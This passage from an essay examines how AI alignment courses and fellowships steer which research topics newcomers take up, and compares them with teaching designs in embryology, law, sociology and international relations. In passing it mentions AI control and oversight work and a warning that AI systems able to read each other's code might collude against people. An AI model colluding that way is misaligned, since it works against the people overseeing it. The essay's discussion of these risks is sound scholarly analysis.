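The separation is less complete than those figures suggest. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used terms from both fields. The conference data also leave out preprints and forum posts, where alignment researchers publish much of their work. The Cambridge course cannot have created the division, because the two fields have different origins. Roytburg and Miller trace safety to philosophical writing about human extinction, and ethics to applied ethics and social research on technology. The course may have helped sustain the division, since none of its main units has been about fairness or discrimination.

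A similar gap exists between technical researchers and those who run studies with human participants. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Every group did fewer studies with people than it wanted, and technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines. Most participants came through one conference that brings the two fields together, so the sample may understate the gap.

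The reasons they gave were largely practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time as a barrier at 2.6, lack of money at 2.3, and preferring not to do such research at 1.3. One interviewee said that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had to abandon a planned $300,000 experiment with people after losing a grant. Some students had supervisors who opposed working with human subjects. A student could face all these obstacles without having taken an alignment course.

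### Why do so few people work on theory?

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He works on theory himself, and he imagines two graduates entering alignment. One looks for a way to extract the information a model has learned when nobody can trust its answers. After a few months she understands why this is so hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. The other works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He produces some small results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding.

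This selection could fill a field with tractable work even if its courses were perfectly balanced. Suppose 100 people a year enter, 50 to work on tractable problems and 50 on hard ones. Each year, 90 per cent of the first group stay but only 50 per cent of the second. The two groups eventually level off at

$$\frac{50}{1-0.9}=500 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{50}{1-0.5}=100,$$

so 17 per cent of researchers work on hard problems. If a new syllabus persuaded 70 of every 100 newcomers to start on hard problems, the share would rise only to 32 per cent. In this example, keeping people on hard problems for longer would do more. If 80 per cent of them stayed each year, the share would be 33 per cent with no change to the syllabus.

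Wentworth adds that people flinch from the hard part of a problem. In his account, a newcomer glimpses it, sees no way to start, and within seconds turns to something easier. The newcomer makes excuses only afterward, and if one excuse stops working, finds another. This may describe some people well, but it is nearly impossible to test, because a researcher who chose a tractable problem for good reasons would look the same as one who had flinched.

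Wentworth assumes that most current work is misguided and refers readers to other essays for the argument. He accepts that the selection would occur even if the easy problems were the right ones. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist with a doctorate. He thinks student clubs in effective altruism, the movement to do good as effectively as possible, mostly bring in undergraduates who lack that skill. A later reviewer of his essay replied that he was wrong about the technical background of people at MATS, and that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is sensibly choosing problems where progress is possible.

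A commenter on Wentworth's essay put more of the blame on BlueDot, for dropping agent foundations and preparing students mainly for empirical work at AI companies. This is a poor explanation for what Wentworth saw, because BlueDot dropped the topic only in March 2024, and he was writing that December about a pattern that had developed over several years. Many of the researchers he criticised had entered the field while the course still taught agent foundations, though the earlier syllabus might have discouraged theorists by giving their subject only one week, late in the course and partly optional.

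The success of large language models fits the timing better. According to one commenter on *PSA*, people had assumed five years earlier that building human-level AI would require a deep understanding of intelligence, and hoped that this understanding would also show how to steer it. Companies then made their models far more capable largely by adding data and computing power. Alignment researchers increasingly asked narrower questions, such as whether someone reading a model's written reasoning can tell when it is misbehaving. This change affected people whether or not they had taken a course.

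Theory may still be useful. Another commenter pointed out that the Alignment Research Center's theoretical methods are meant for language models, and quoted a passage they had written ten years earlier, when they already considered large neural networks a plausible route to human-level AI. Others doubted that trial and error can work when the first serious error might kill everyone. In defense of theory, one cited general relativity, which Einstein derived largely from principles before most of the evidence for it existed. Someone replied that general relativity is famous for being an exception.

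### Funders, companies and friends

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with strong ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. A small circle of like-minded donors supports both research organisations and training programmes such as MATS. If these donors favour a topic, they can pay for both the training and the jobs that follow. Courses and research would then resemble each other even if neither had influenced the other.

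Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. If the field grows by 20 per cent a year, it will be only about 1.7 times as large after the same period. The people who choose among applicants therefore strongly influence which interests survive, probably more than whoever writes the reading list.

Companies also affect which topics researchers choose. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that communications, policy and legal staff reviewed papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. Many researchers believe they have to work at a company to study the most advanced models, although access varies even among employees.

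Close personal ties may explain why ideas spread quickly among alignment researchers, but they don't explain why empirical ideas spread further than theoretical ones. Researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often live with, date and work with one another, and, according to Transformer, they may mistake groupthink for truth. Newcomers join this community through online forums, career advice and prize competitions as well as courses. Theorists also depend on personal ties. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, said it was much easier to consider applicants he already knew than to vet strangers.

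### The rise and partial retreat of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is a useful test because the alignment course has taught it since 2022, and one of its main methods has lost favour in that time.

That method is the sparse autoencoder. As a neural network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers try to describe the list as a combination of a few recognisable concepts:

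$$x \approx f_1d_1+f_2d_2+\dots+f_nd_n.$$

Here $x$ is the list, each $d$ is a pattern that stands for a concept, and each $f$ is the strength of that concept. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Suppose the list is (3, 4) and there are three patterns: (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for legal language and (0.6, 0.8) for insults. The list could be 3 units of French plus 4 of legal language, or 5 units of insults. A sparse autoencoder favours the second description because it needs only one concept. But the simplest description doesn't necessarily explain what the network is doing.

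Interpretability took up half a week of the course in Ngo's plan for early 2022, and in June 2024 its readings were the most highly rated. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called interpretability "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field". In 2025, Arb Research estimated that 100 to 200 people were trying to reverse-engineer models and another 50 to 100 were working on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

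Ngo built his syllabus mostly from existing work, so the course did not start this research. It may have sped up the growth, but estimates for a single year can't show that. People who trained elsewhere had also been studying how language models work. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that deals with computers and human language, have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing their methods. So researchers did not need alignment courses to take up these questions, although the newcomers' training seems to have left out some of the earlier answers.

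Dan Hendrycks attributes the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. He isn't neutral, since he promotes a rival approach and has his own course. But in a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe also pointed to incentives to work in the field, such as students' need for advisers and funders' need for people to fund.

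In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave the method lower priority. Later that year, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and the publication Transformer reported that the company was effectively pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. In the pragmatic approach, researchers start with a specific safety problem, try simple tools, and check whether those tools help on a measurable task. They no longer aim to reverse-engineer a whole model first.

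Other critics had found more basic problems. Arb Research lists one paper showing that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. In the example above, one autoencoder might find insults and another French legal language. According to the title of a second paper, sparse autoencoders can "interpret" networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing, so finding a neat set of concepts in a model is weak evidence that anyone has understood it.

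Nanda has taught interpretability to many newcomers and could have defended the method for years, but his team changed direction after testing it. Delbrück similarly began working on lambda soon after Lwoff showed that lysogeny was real. Students and other laboratories may take longer to change direction. Arb Research's 2025 list has 44 entries under sparse coding, more than for any other kind of interpretability, though some of that work must have begun before the negative results came out. BlueDot still had an interpretability unit in 2026, which is reasonable because Nanda's team gave up one method, not the whole subject.

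DeepMind's researchers were checking a method they had used themselves, and outside checks may be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. Navaie was the only coder, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. If outside checks are this rare, students have little besides a method's popularity and its inventors' own tests to judge whether it works.

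Interpretability is therefore only limited evidence that courses steer research. BlueDot and similar courses probably supplied recruits and made the topic look central. But companies and donors had more influence over how many of those recruits found work, and the best-known team changed direction despite what newcomers were learning.

### The case for a shared introduction

The commenter who criticised BlueDot wanted another course with a better selection of readings, rather than a return to newcomers finding their own way. They thought good explanations of the hardest problems already existed, but were so scattered that only dedicated readers with plenty of time and good taste would find them. Most disputes over the syllabus are likewise about what a course should teach. Wentworth is closer to an exception, since he thinks nothing can replace years of technical study.

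A common starting point also makes criticism easier. *PSA* was posted after a conversation with someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was working on superintelligence. Much of the discussion that followed was about what "alignment" means. A course could teach the competing definitions in an hour, and people who knew them could go straight to the real disagreement, which is whether methods that work now will keep working.

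Courses also save researchers time. If 700 newcomers a year each needed five hours of explanation, providing it one person at a time would take researchers 3,500 hours, or about two years of full-time work. That would be a serious loss to an area like agent foundations, where few people could give the explanations. With a course, a researcher can write an explanation once and answer questions from people who have read it.

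The argument from time is strongest if very little time is left. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built a model to predict when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. If AI can do most alignment research within a couple of years, someone who spends two years reading widely before choosing a problem may finish too late to contribute. A 30-hour course that gets them working within weeks would be far more useful, even if its account of the field is somewhat narrow. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people with such short timelines may not want to stop and write papers.

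This is a good reason to keep the course short, but it does not settle which topics to include. Many researchers hope that the next generation of models will help to align later ones. People would then spend less time doing research and more time deciding what to ask the models for and whether to trust their answers. Someone who had learned only one idea of what could go wrong might be quick to accept a solution to the wrong problem. Even if the shortest forecasts are right, there would be time to spend an hour on a rival view.

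### Is alignment waiting for a paradigm?

Wentworth had hoped that alignment would move from being "pre-paradigmatic" to having a paradigm, and then progress much faster. The term comes from Kuhn, who used "paradigm" to mean what a field shares once one of its rival schools has won. Courses have used similar language. Ngo's 2022 plan, for example, includes a week on "other paradigms".

This way of talking is itself a problem framing, because it implies that alignment resembles electricity before Franklin, so that disagreement is a sign of immaturity and agreement will be progress. An engineer might not expect such agreement. Aircraft designers use different methods against metal fatigue, fire and pilot error, and they aren't waiting for one theory to replace them all. Roytburg and Miller say that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as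 a problem of justice, and they think a good system needs both. If they are right, the field would lose something by converging on either view.

Another reviewer of Wentworth's essay, who admired much of it, thought it somewhat counterproductive even to define alignment as a field that exists to solve one big problem, because people can also do excellent work by following their curiosity towards a deeper scientific understanding. A student who has learned to ask how each project contributes to solving that problem might dismiss such work too early.

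The objection is right that "pre-paradigmatic" is not a neutral description. There is less evidence that courses are responsible for its use, since researchers can pick the idea up from Kuhn or from one another. The label is also useful to beginners, who can learn from it that the people who wrote the syllabus may have misunderstood the problem.

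## Which teaching designs have kept rival approaches alive?

Warning beginners that the syllabus may be wrong doesn't give them another approach to work on. Teachers in other fields have also tried to supply alternatives. Some replace the people in charge every few years or print the losing side of an argument. Others teach several schools of thought at once or return to questions that researchers have dropped.

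### New directors at Woods Hole

The Marine Biological Laboratory at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, has run a summer course on embryos since 1893. Two directors now run it for limited terms, and the theme and instructors change from week to week. According to the laboratory's *For MBL Course Directors, It's a Labor of Love*, most of the six people who became directors of its advanced courses in 2024 signed up for five years. A new director who thinks fruit flies get too much attention can invite people who study squid without having to persuade their predecessor.

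New directors have not always changed the course. Hubert Goodrich ran it from 1922 to 1942. According to the Marine Biological Laboratory, two of his instructors in 1939, Viktor Hamburger and Oscar Schotté, were teaching what they had learned in Hans Spemann's laboratory in Germany. Spemann's group transplanted pieces of amphibian embryos and studied the "organizer", a region that directs the development of surrounding tissue. Hamburger succeeded Goodrich, and three more directors followed before 1962. Yet *The Marine Biological Laboratory Embryology Course*, a history of the course, notes that the list of books students should own hardly changed in the 1940s and 1950s. Hamburger may have seen little reason to change the course, since he had already taught it for five years when he took charge. The laboratory now says in its *Course History* that Spemann's success led to decades of experiments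 that ignored cells and molecules, and accepts that such fashions no doubt affected the course too.

The first major changes came in 1972, when Eric Davidson of Caltech became director and built each summer around one area of research. The 1972 course focused on how materials in different parts of an egg affect the embryo, the 1973 course on how eggs store genetic information, and the 1974 course on how genes are arranged and regulated. Later directors chose cell surfaces, signals between cells and the formation of patterns. A question missing one summer could therefore be the main subject of the next. But embryologists were broadening their research anyway. Crowe, Dietrich and colleagues found in *The diversification of developmental biology* (2015) that even the influence of molecular biology can't account for the range of new research after the Second World War, so one summer course is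 even less likely to have been the main cause.

The course's animals have become more varied too. In 2013, according to a grant report on Grantome, students worked with standard laboratory animals such as fruit flies, mice and zebrafish, but also with beetles, horseshoe crabs, squid and comb jellies. Over two summers, they prepared material for the most complete record so far of which genes are active as one species of comb jelly develops. Biologists usually stick to standard animals for much the same reasons that Delbrück's group stuck to seven phages. A course removes much of the difficulty of trying an unusual animal when it provides both the animal and methods that work on it.

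The clearest example of the course changing someone's research involves planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a tiny fragment. The Marine Biological Laboratory's *course structure and modules* describes them as a key animal for studying regeneration until the mid-twentieth century, when biologists turned to animals better suited to genetics. Alejandro Sánchez Alvarado took the course in 1995 to find out what animals he could study besides frogs. In The Node's *An interview with Alejandro Sánchez Alvarado* (2013), he recalls returning the next summer, cutting up whatever came out of the sea to see what would regrow, and finding that almost everything did. At Woods Hole he also found a 1901 book on regeneration by Thomas Hunt Morgan, who had studied planarians before concentrating on fruit flies. Sánchez Alvarado switched to planarians and later, as co-director of the course,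 brought in other neglected animals.

Jaume Baguñà of the University of Barcelona posted a correction under the interview. His laboratory had worked on planarians since the 1970s. Phil Newmark, who joined Sánchez Alvarado in this work, had learned the basics in Barcelona and brought worms from there. So the approach had survived in Spain while American biologists neglected it, much as research on lysogeny survived in Paris. Woods Hole helped Sánchez Alvarado find the question, but much of the expertise came from people who had never stopped studying planarians.

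Other former students say that the course changed their direction. The Marine Biological Laboratory's *Embryology 130th Anniversary Celebration* includes a tribute from Billie Swalla, who took the course in 1983, fell in love with the eggs of sea squirts, and studied them for the next 40 years. But she came to the course because a textbook had already convinced her that these eggs held the secret of life. The laboratory also collected the tributes for a celebration, and former students whose research stayed the same had less reason to contribute.

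The course takes six weeks and needs two full-time directors. Since the 1960s it has increasingly aimed at doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who can cope with a new animal every week, and it is no longer meant for beginners. The directors appointed in 2024 all had previous experience of the laboratory's advanced courses, many of them as students. Their experience probably helps them teach well, but choosing directors this way makes it unlikely that the job will go to someone who objects to the whole tradition.

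### Dissents in law casebooks

American law students learn largely from casebooks, collections of edited court opinions. When appeals judges disagree, the majority's opinion decides the case, and a judge on the losing side can publish a dissent. Casebooks often print part of an important dissent straight after the majority opinion, so students can compare how two judges reached opposite conclusions from the same facts.

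Keene (2023), in *Teaching Dissents*, argues that judges often hide the choices they make when they interpret facts. A majority opinion tends to draw attention away from conflict, while a dissent can show where the majority made a choice and what else it could have chosen. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), for example, the Supreme Court's majority held that government agents had not conducted a search when they tapped the telephones of suspected bootleggers, because they had not physically entered the suspects' homes or offices. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the Constitution protects privacy whatever device the government uses. A student who reads his dissent as well as the majority opinion learns not just a rule about trespass but also that the rule depended on a disputable idea of what a search is. The Court abandoned the rule in 1967.

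Columbia Magazine's *Book Review* of a history by Melvin Urofsky reports that many American protections of free speech, racial equality and individual liberty began as dissents. Charles Evans Hughes, later Chief Justice, wrote in 1928 that a dissent appeals "to the intelligence of a future day". But historians pay most attention to the dissents that eventually won, and many others had no effect. Courts publish dissents whether or not a casebook reprints them, so a later judge could have found Brandeis's argument without having read it as a student. Measuring what casebooks contribute would require comparing lawyers who studied the dissents with lawyers who did not.

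Dissents also cover a narrower range of views than they seem to. The dissenter must be a judge ruling on the same case, so someone who thinks the court should have asked a different question may not appear at all. Keene recommends that teachers use other writings as well. Beginners may find dissents confusing. Georgetown Legal English's *Dissents, LLM students and learning to read cases* notes that a dissent can seem extraneous to students from civil law countries, where law rests mainly on written codes. These students have to follow the dissent's argument carefully and then remember that it is not the law.

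Other subjects could use this design too. In about a page, a statistics textbook could describe the school whose new reading method did better in 14 of 20 pairs, then give the conclusion Fisher would have drawn, followed by Neyman's. Students would then be less likely to mistake the two theories for one.

### Teaching several schools side by side

Introductory sociology textbooks commonly present three perspectives and apply them to one topic after another. A functionalist might say that school examinations help society by matching people to suitable jobs. A conflict theorist might say that they let wealthy families pass on their advantages. A symbolic interactionist would watch what happens in the classroom, where a pupil who has failed may start to act like a pupil the teachers consider slow. Beginners can learn this scheme in an hour and use it on any subject.

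All three explanations could be partly true, so students rarely have to decide between them or work out what evidence would count against one. Many textbooks also still give functionalism equal space, although it lost most of its followers among researchers in the 1960s and 1970s. Students who memorise the three names may conclude that sociologists today belong to three camps.

Teachers of international relations use a similar list of "isms". A class might discuss why the United States worries more about North Korea's nuclear weapons than about Britain's larger arsenal. A realist, who thinks that states compete for power and security, might point to the rivals that Britain and the United States share. A liberal might point to democracy, trade and common institutions, and a constructivist might say that the two countries see each other as friends.

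The Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP) at the College of William & Mary compared this way of teaching with published research. In 2011 Daniel Maliniak and three colleagues combined surveys of American academics with a database of every article that 12 leading journals had published since 1980. The academics believed, and taught their students, that realism, liberalism, Marxism and constructivism divided the discipline. But most of the articles did not advance a theory from any of the four. Realism, which critics often describe as dominant, never dominated the journals in that period.

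This is quite good evidence that the list is out of date as a map of research. It also suggests that the list did little to limit what researchers studied, since they moved on to other questions, much as economists did while teaching from textbooks modelled on Samuelson's. It is less clear whether the list kept any school alive. Realism may have stayed in the classroom because it still had followers, or it may have kept its followers because every student heard of it.

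The political scientist David Lake argued in 2011 that the isms do harm. In his view, they had become something like academic sects, whose members start from fixed assumptions and look for cases that fit. His textbook with Jeffry Frieden and Kenneth Schultz is instead organised around interests, interactions and institutions, so students can analyse a trade dispute without first choosing a school. But a student who thinks those three concepts leave out something important has no rival framework to compare them with, as in a standard economics course.

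### Questions that researchers gave up

The philosopher Hasok Chang accepts Kuhn's point that specialists have to stop asking some questions to make progress on others. He therefore proposes that historians and philosophers of science take up the questions and ideas that specialists have abandoned, an approach he calls "complementary science". This work would add to what specialists know without trying to replace it.

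Chang's best-known example, from *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is the boiling point of water. Students learn that pure water boils at 100 °C at normal pressure. But eighteenth-century scientists calibrating thermometers found that the boiling point depended on the vessel and on how much air the water contained. Jean-André De Luc removed the dissolved air and heated water well above 100 °C before it boiled. Chang repeated some of these experiments and saw similar variation. Specialists know that liquids can overheat this way, so the example doesn't overturn any physics. But a student who gets 102 °C in a school laboratory will usually assume they made a mistake, much as a student who knew only the T phages would have misread the survivors of a lysogenic infection.

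At University College London, Chang also turned the idea into a course. Undergraduates researched the history of chlorine, and each year's class inherited and improved the previous class's work. Chang and Catherine Jackson edited the results into *An Element of Controversy* (2007). The book shows that beginners can do original work on neglected questions if they have several years of notes to build on, but it doesn't show that any chemist changed direction as a result. Sánchez Alvarado's discovery of Morgan's book is better evidence that an old question can restart research, though nobody had planned that discovery as a lesson.

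This design takes a lot of time, and researchers abandoned most questions for good reasons. Scholars can also disagree about which ones deserve another look. Kitcher thought that Priestley was probably unreasonable to defend phlogiston in the 1790s, whereas Chang has argued that chemists dropped the theory too early. A beginner who studies such a dispute before learning modern chemistry may conclude that everything is equally uncertain.

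### How MATS divides its places

Alignment courses now use versions of several of these designs. MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors, can influence the field most directly through its choice of mentors. For the winter 2025 round, 87 people applied to be mentors and requested a total of 223 fellows, but MATS supported only about 80 fellows and around 40 mentors. Choosing the mentors therefore largely determined which topics newcomers would work on. MATS set up an independent advisory board to help choose mentors. It also deliberately reduced the share of its programme devoted to interpretability and increased the shares for evaluations and for oversight and control.

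The board does a similar job to the planner in Kitcher's model, who moves some chemists off the better method because extra people there add little. Whether the change made alignment research more varied depends on how crowded each topic already was. Arb Research estimated that AI control had far fewer people than interpretability, so moving places to control probably spread people more evenly. Evaluations was already a large area, so the case for moving places there has to rest on the work being more useful. An independent board can correct for the preferences of MATS staff, but members who share the staff's friends and funders may also share their preferences.

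MATS had changed its mentors even more a year earlier, in winter 2024, when 16 of its 20 mentors were new, according to MATS. The research it links to that round includes many papers on interpretability and a theoretical paper on the running time of abstract machines, co-written by the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy. MATS also stopped using Ngo's Alignment 201 and wrote its own curriculum about "key safety cruxes", the questions on which people's disagreements depend. That is closer to a casebook than to a survey of techniques, because students start from what researchers disagree about.

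These choices clearly changed what fellows worked on during the programme. It would take several years to learn whether they also changed what fellows did afterwards. The board also does little for people who have just heard of alignment, since MATS mostly takes people who are ready to do research.

### Routes into alignment from other fields

An introductory course can lose people by starting from a subject they don't know. A biologist who has spent years on how evolution produces purposeful behaviour may have useful ideas about goals in AI systems, but might give up on a course that begins with training neural networks. In 2023, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) ran an eight-week reading group called Key Phenomena in AI Risk for people from fields such as philosophy, biology and the social sciences. It probably helped them talk to alignment researchers,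 though some might have learned to do so without it.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) offers mathematicians several starting points, depending on their branch of mathematics. Logicians and game theorists can start with cooperation between AI systems, probabilists with goals and beliefs, and algebraists with the concepts that a neural network learns. Each section explains at least one theorem and ends with at least one open problem that requires no experience in AI safety.

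The logic section starts with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it defects if its opponent's code has even one extra space. Another, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, whether each one cooperates seems to depend on whether the other does.

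A theorem by the logician Martin Löb breaks the deadlock. Let $\varphi$ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and let $\Box\varphi$ mean "there is a proof of $\varphi$". The theorem says that for any statement $\varphi$,

$$\text{if a proof exists of } \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then a proof exists of } \varphi.$$

FairBots search for proofs and act on what they find. If there were a proof of $\varphi$, the statement that both cooperate, each would find the proof it needs and cooperate. This implication, $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem $\varphi$ is provable too, and both programs cooperate. FairBot also can't be exploited, as long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion about what a program will do. A real program can't search forever, and Levine's open problem is how long the proofs have to be.

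This work belongs to agent foundations, which BlueDot dropped from its course, and a logician can start on it without training a model. Levine also states the problem differently from the Cambridge course, describing a safe AI system as one whose internal workings people can understand, whose behaviour they can adjust, and which interacts well with people and other AI systems. A mathematician could work on those interactions without first asking whether an AI has learned the wrong goal.

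Levine's paper came out in September 2026, so it is too early to say whether it has brought in anyone new. Mathematicians may choose the tidiest problem over the most useful one. Today's AI systems are mostly neural networks and can't easily prove how another system will behave. Levine warns that AI systems able to read each other's code might also collude against people. AI systems now help to prove theorems, so some of the open problems may soon be solved. Mathematicians may then contribute more by finding good definitions than by solving the problems on the list.

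### Rival readings at Harvard

Barak's Harvard course assigned rival views in its first week. Students read an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and expect it to spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development and become superhuman within about five years. Three students, Jay, Natalia and Atticus, described the discussion. One objection to *AI 2027* was that people take a long time to adopt new technology. Atticus replied that the dangers in the scenario come mainly from competition and from AI used inside laboratories, which doesn't depend on public adoption. The objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison was that electricity could never improve itself.

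As in a casebook, each reading exposed an assumption that students might have missed in the other. Barak's first lecture did the same with alignment by comparing abstract principles, training in good character and detailed written specifications of how a model should behave. The students' notes show that they could argue about this in the first week. But Jay already helped run Harvard's AI safety student group, so complete beginners might have a less lively discussion.

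Barak's guest speakers came from several organisations, but he says in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that OpenAI speakers were easier for him to get and that he knew which of them would suit the course. A reader was surprised, because other AI safety programmes had attracted speakers from across the field. Barak replied that he also wanted each lecture to build on the previous ones, rather than a series of stock talks. Because Barak disclosed his job at OpenAI, students can allow for his interests, but newcomers to the field may not know which topics an OpenAI employee would be likely to leave out.

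The course was so broad that Barak called it a "tasting menu", and many of its topics deserved courses of their own. When one group exercise ran long, he had to postpone a student experiment and skip some material.

### The designs compared

The table shows the main channel through which each design could affect research.

| Design | Main channel | Evidence that it helps rival approaches | Cost in time or confusion |
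|---|---|---|---|
| New directors and themes (Woods Hole) | Tools and materials | Moderate for changes to the course; mostly personal accounts for changes to research | Six weeks and two full-time directors; too varied for most beginners |
| Dissents in casebooks | Worked examples | Weak: some dissents later became law, but perhaps without the casebooks' help | Extra reading; students may confuse the dissent with the law |
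| Schools side by side | Vocabulary | Weak: in international relations, most research no longer fits the schools | About an hour to learn; can make old divisions look current |
| Abandoned questions | Worked examples | A few individual cases | Months of work; settled questions may look open |
| Advisory board and quotas (MATS) | Access to mentors | Good for what fellows work on during the programme; none yet for later careers | Little extra time for students; fewer places in popular topics |
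| Separate routes for other disciplines | Selection | Very weak: the mathematicians' route is only months old | Low for specialists; they may choose tidy problems that matter little |
| Rival readings and varied speakers (Harvard) | Worked examples | Weak: notes from a few well-prepared students | Less depth; lectures may not fit together |
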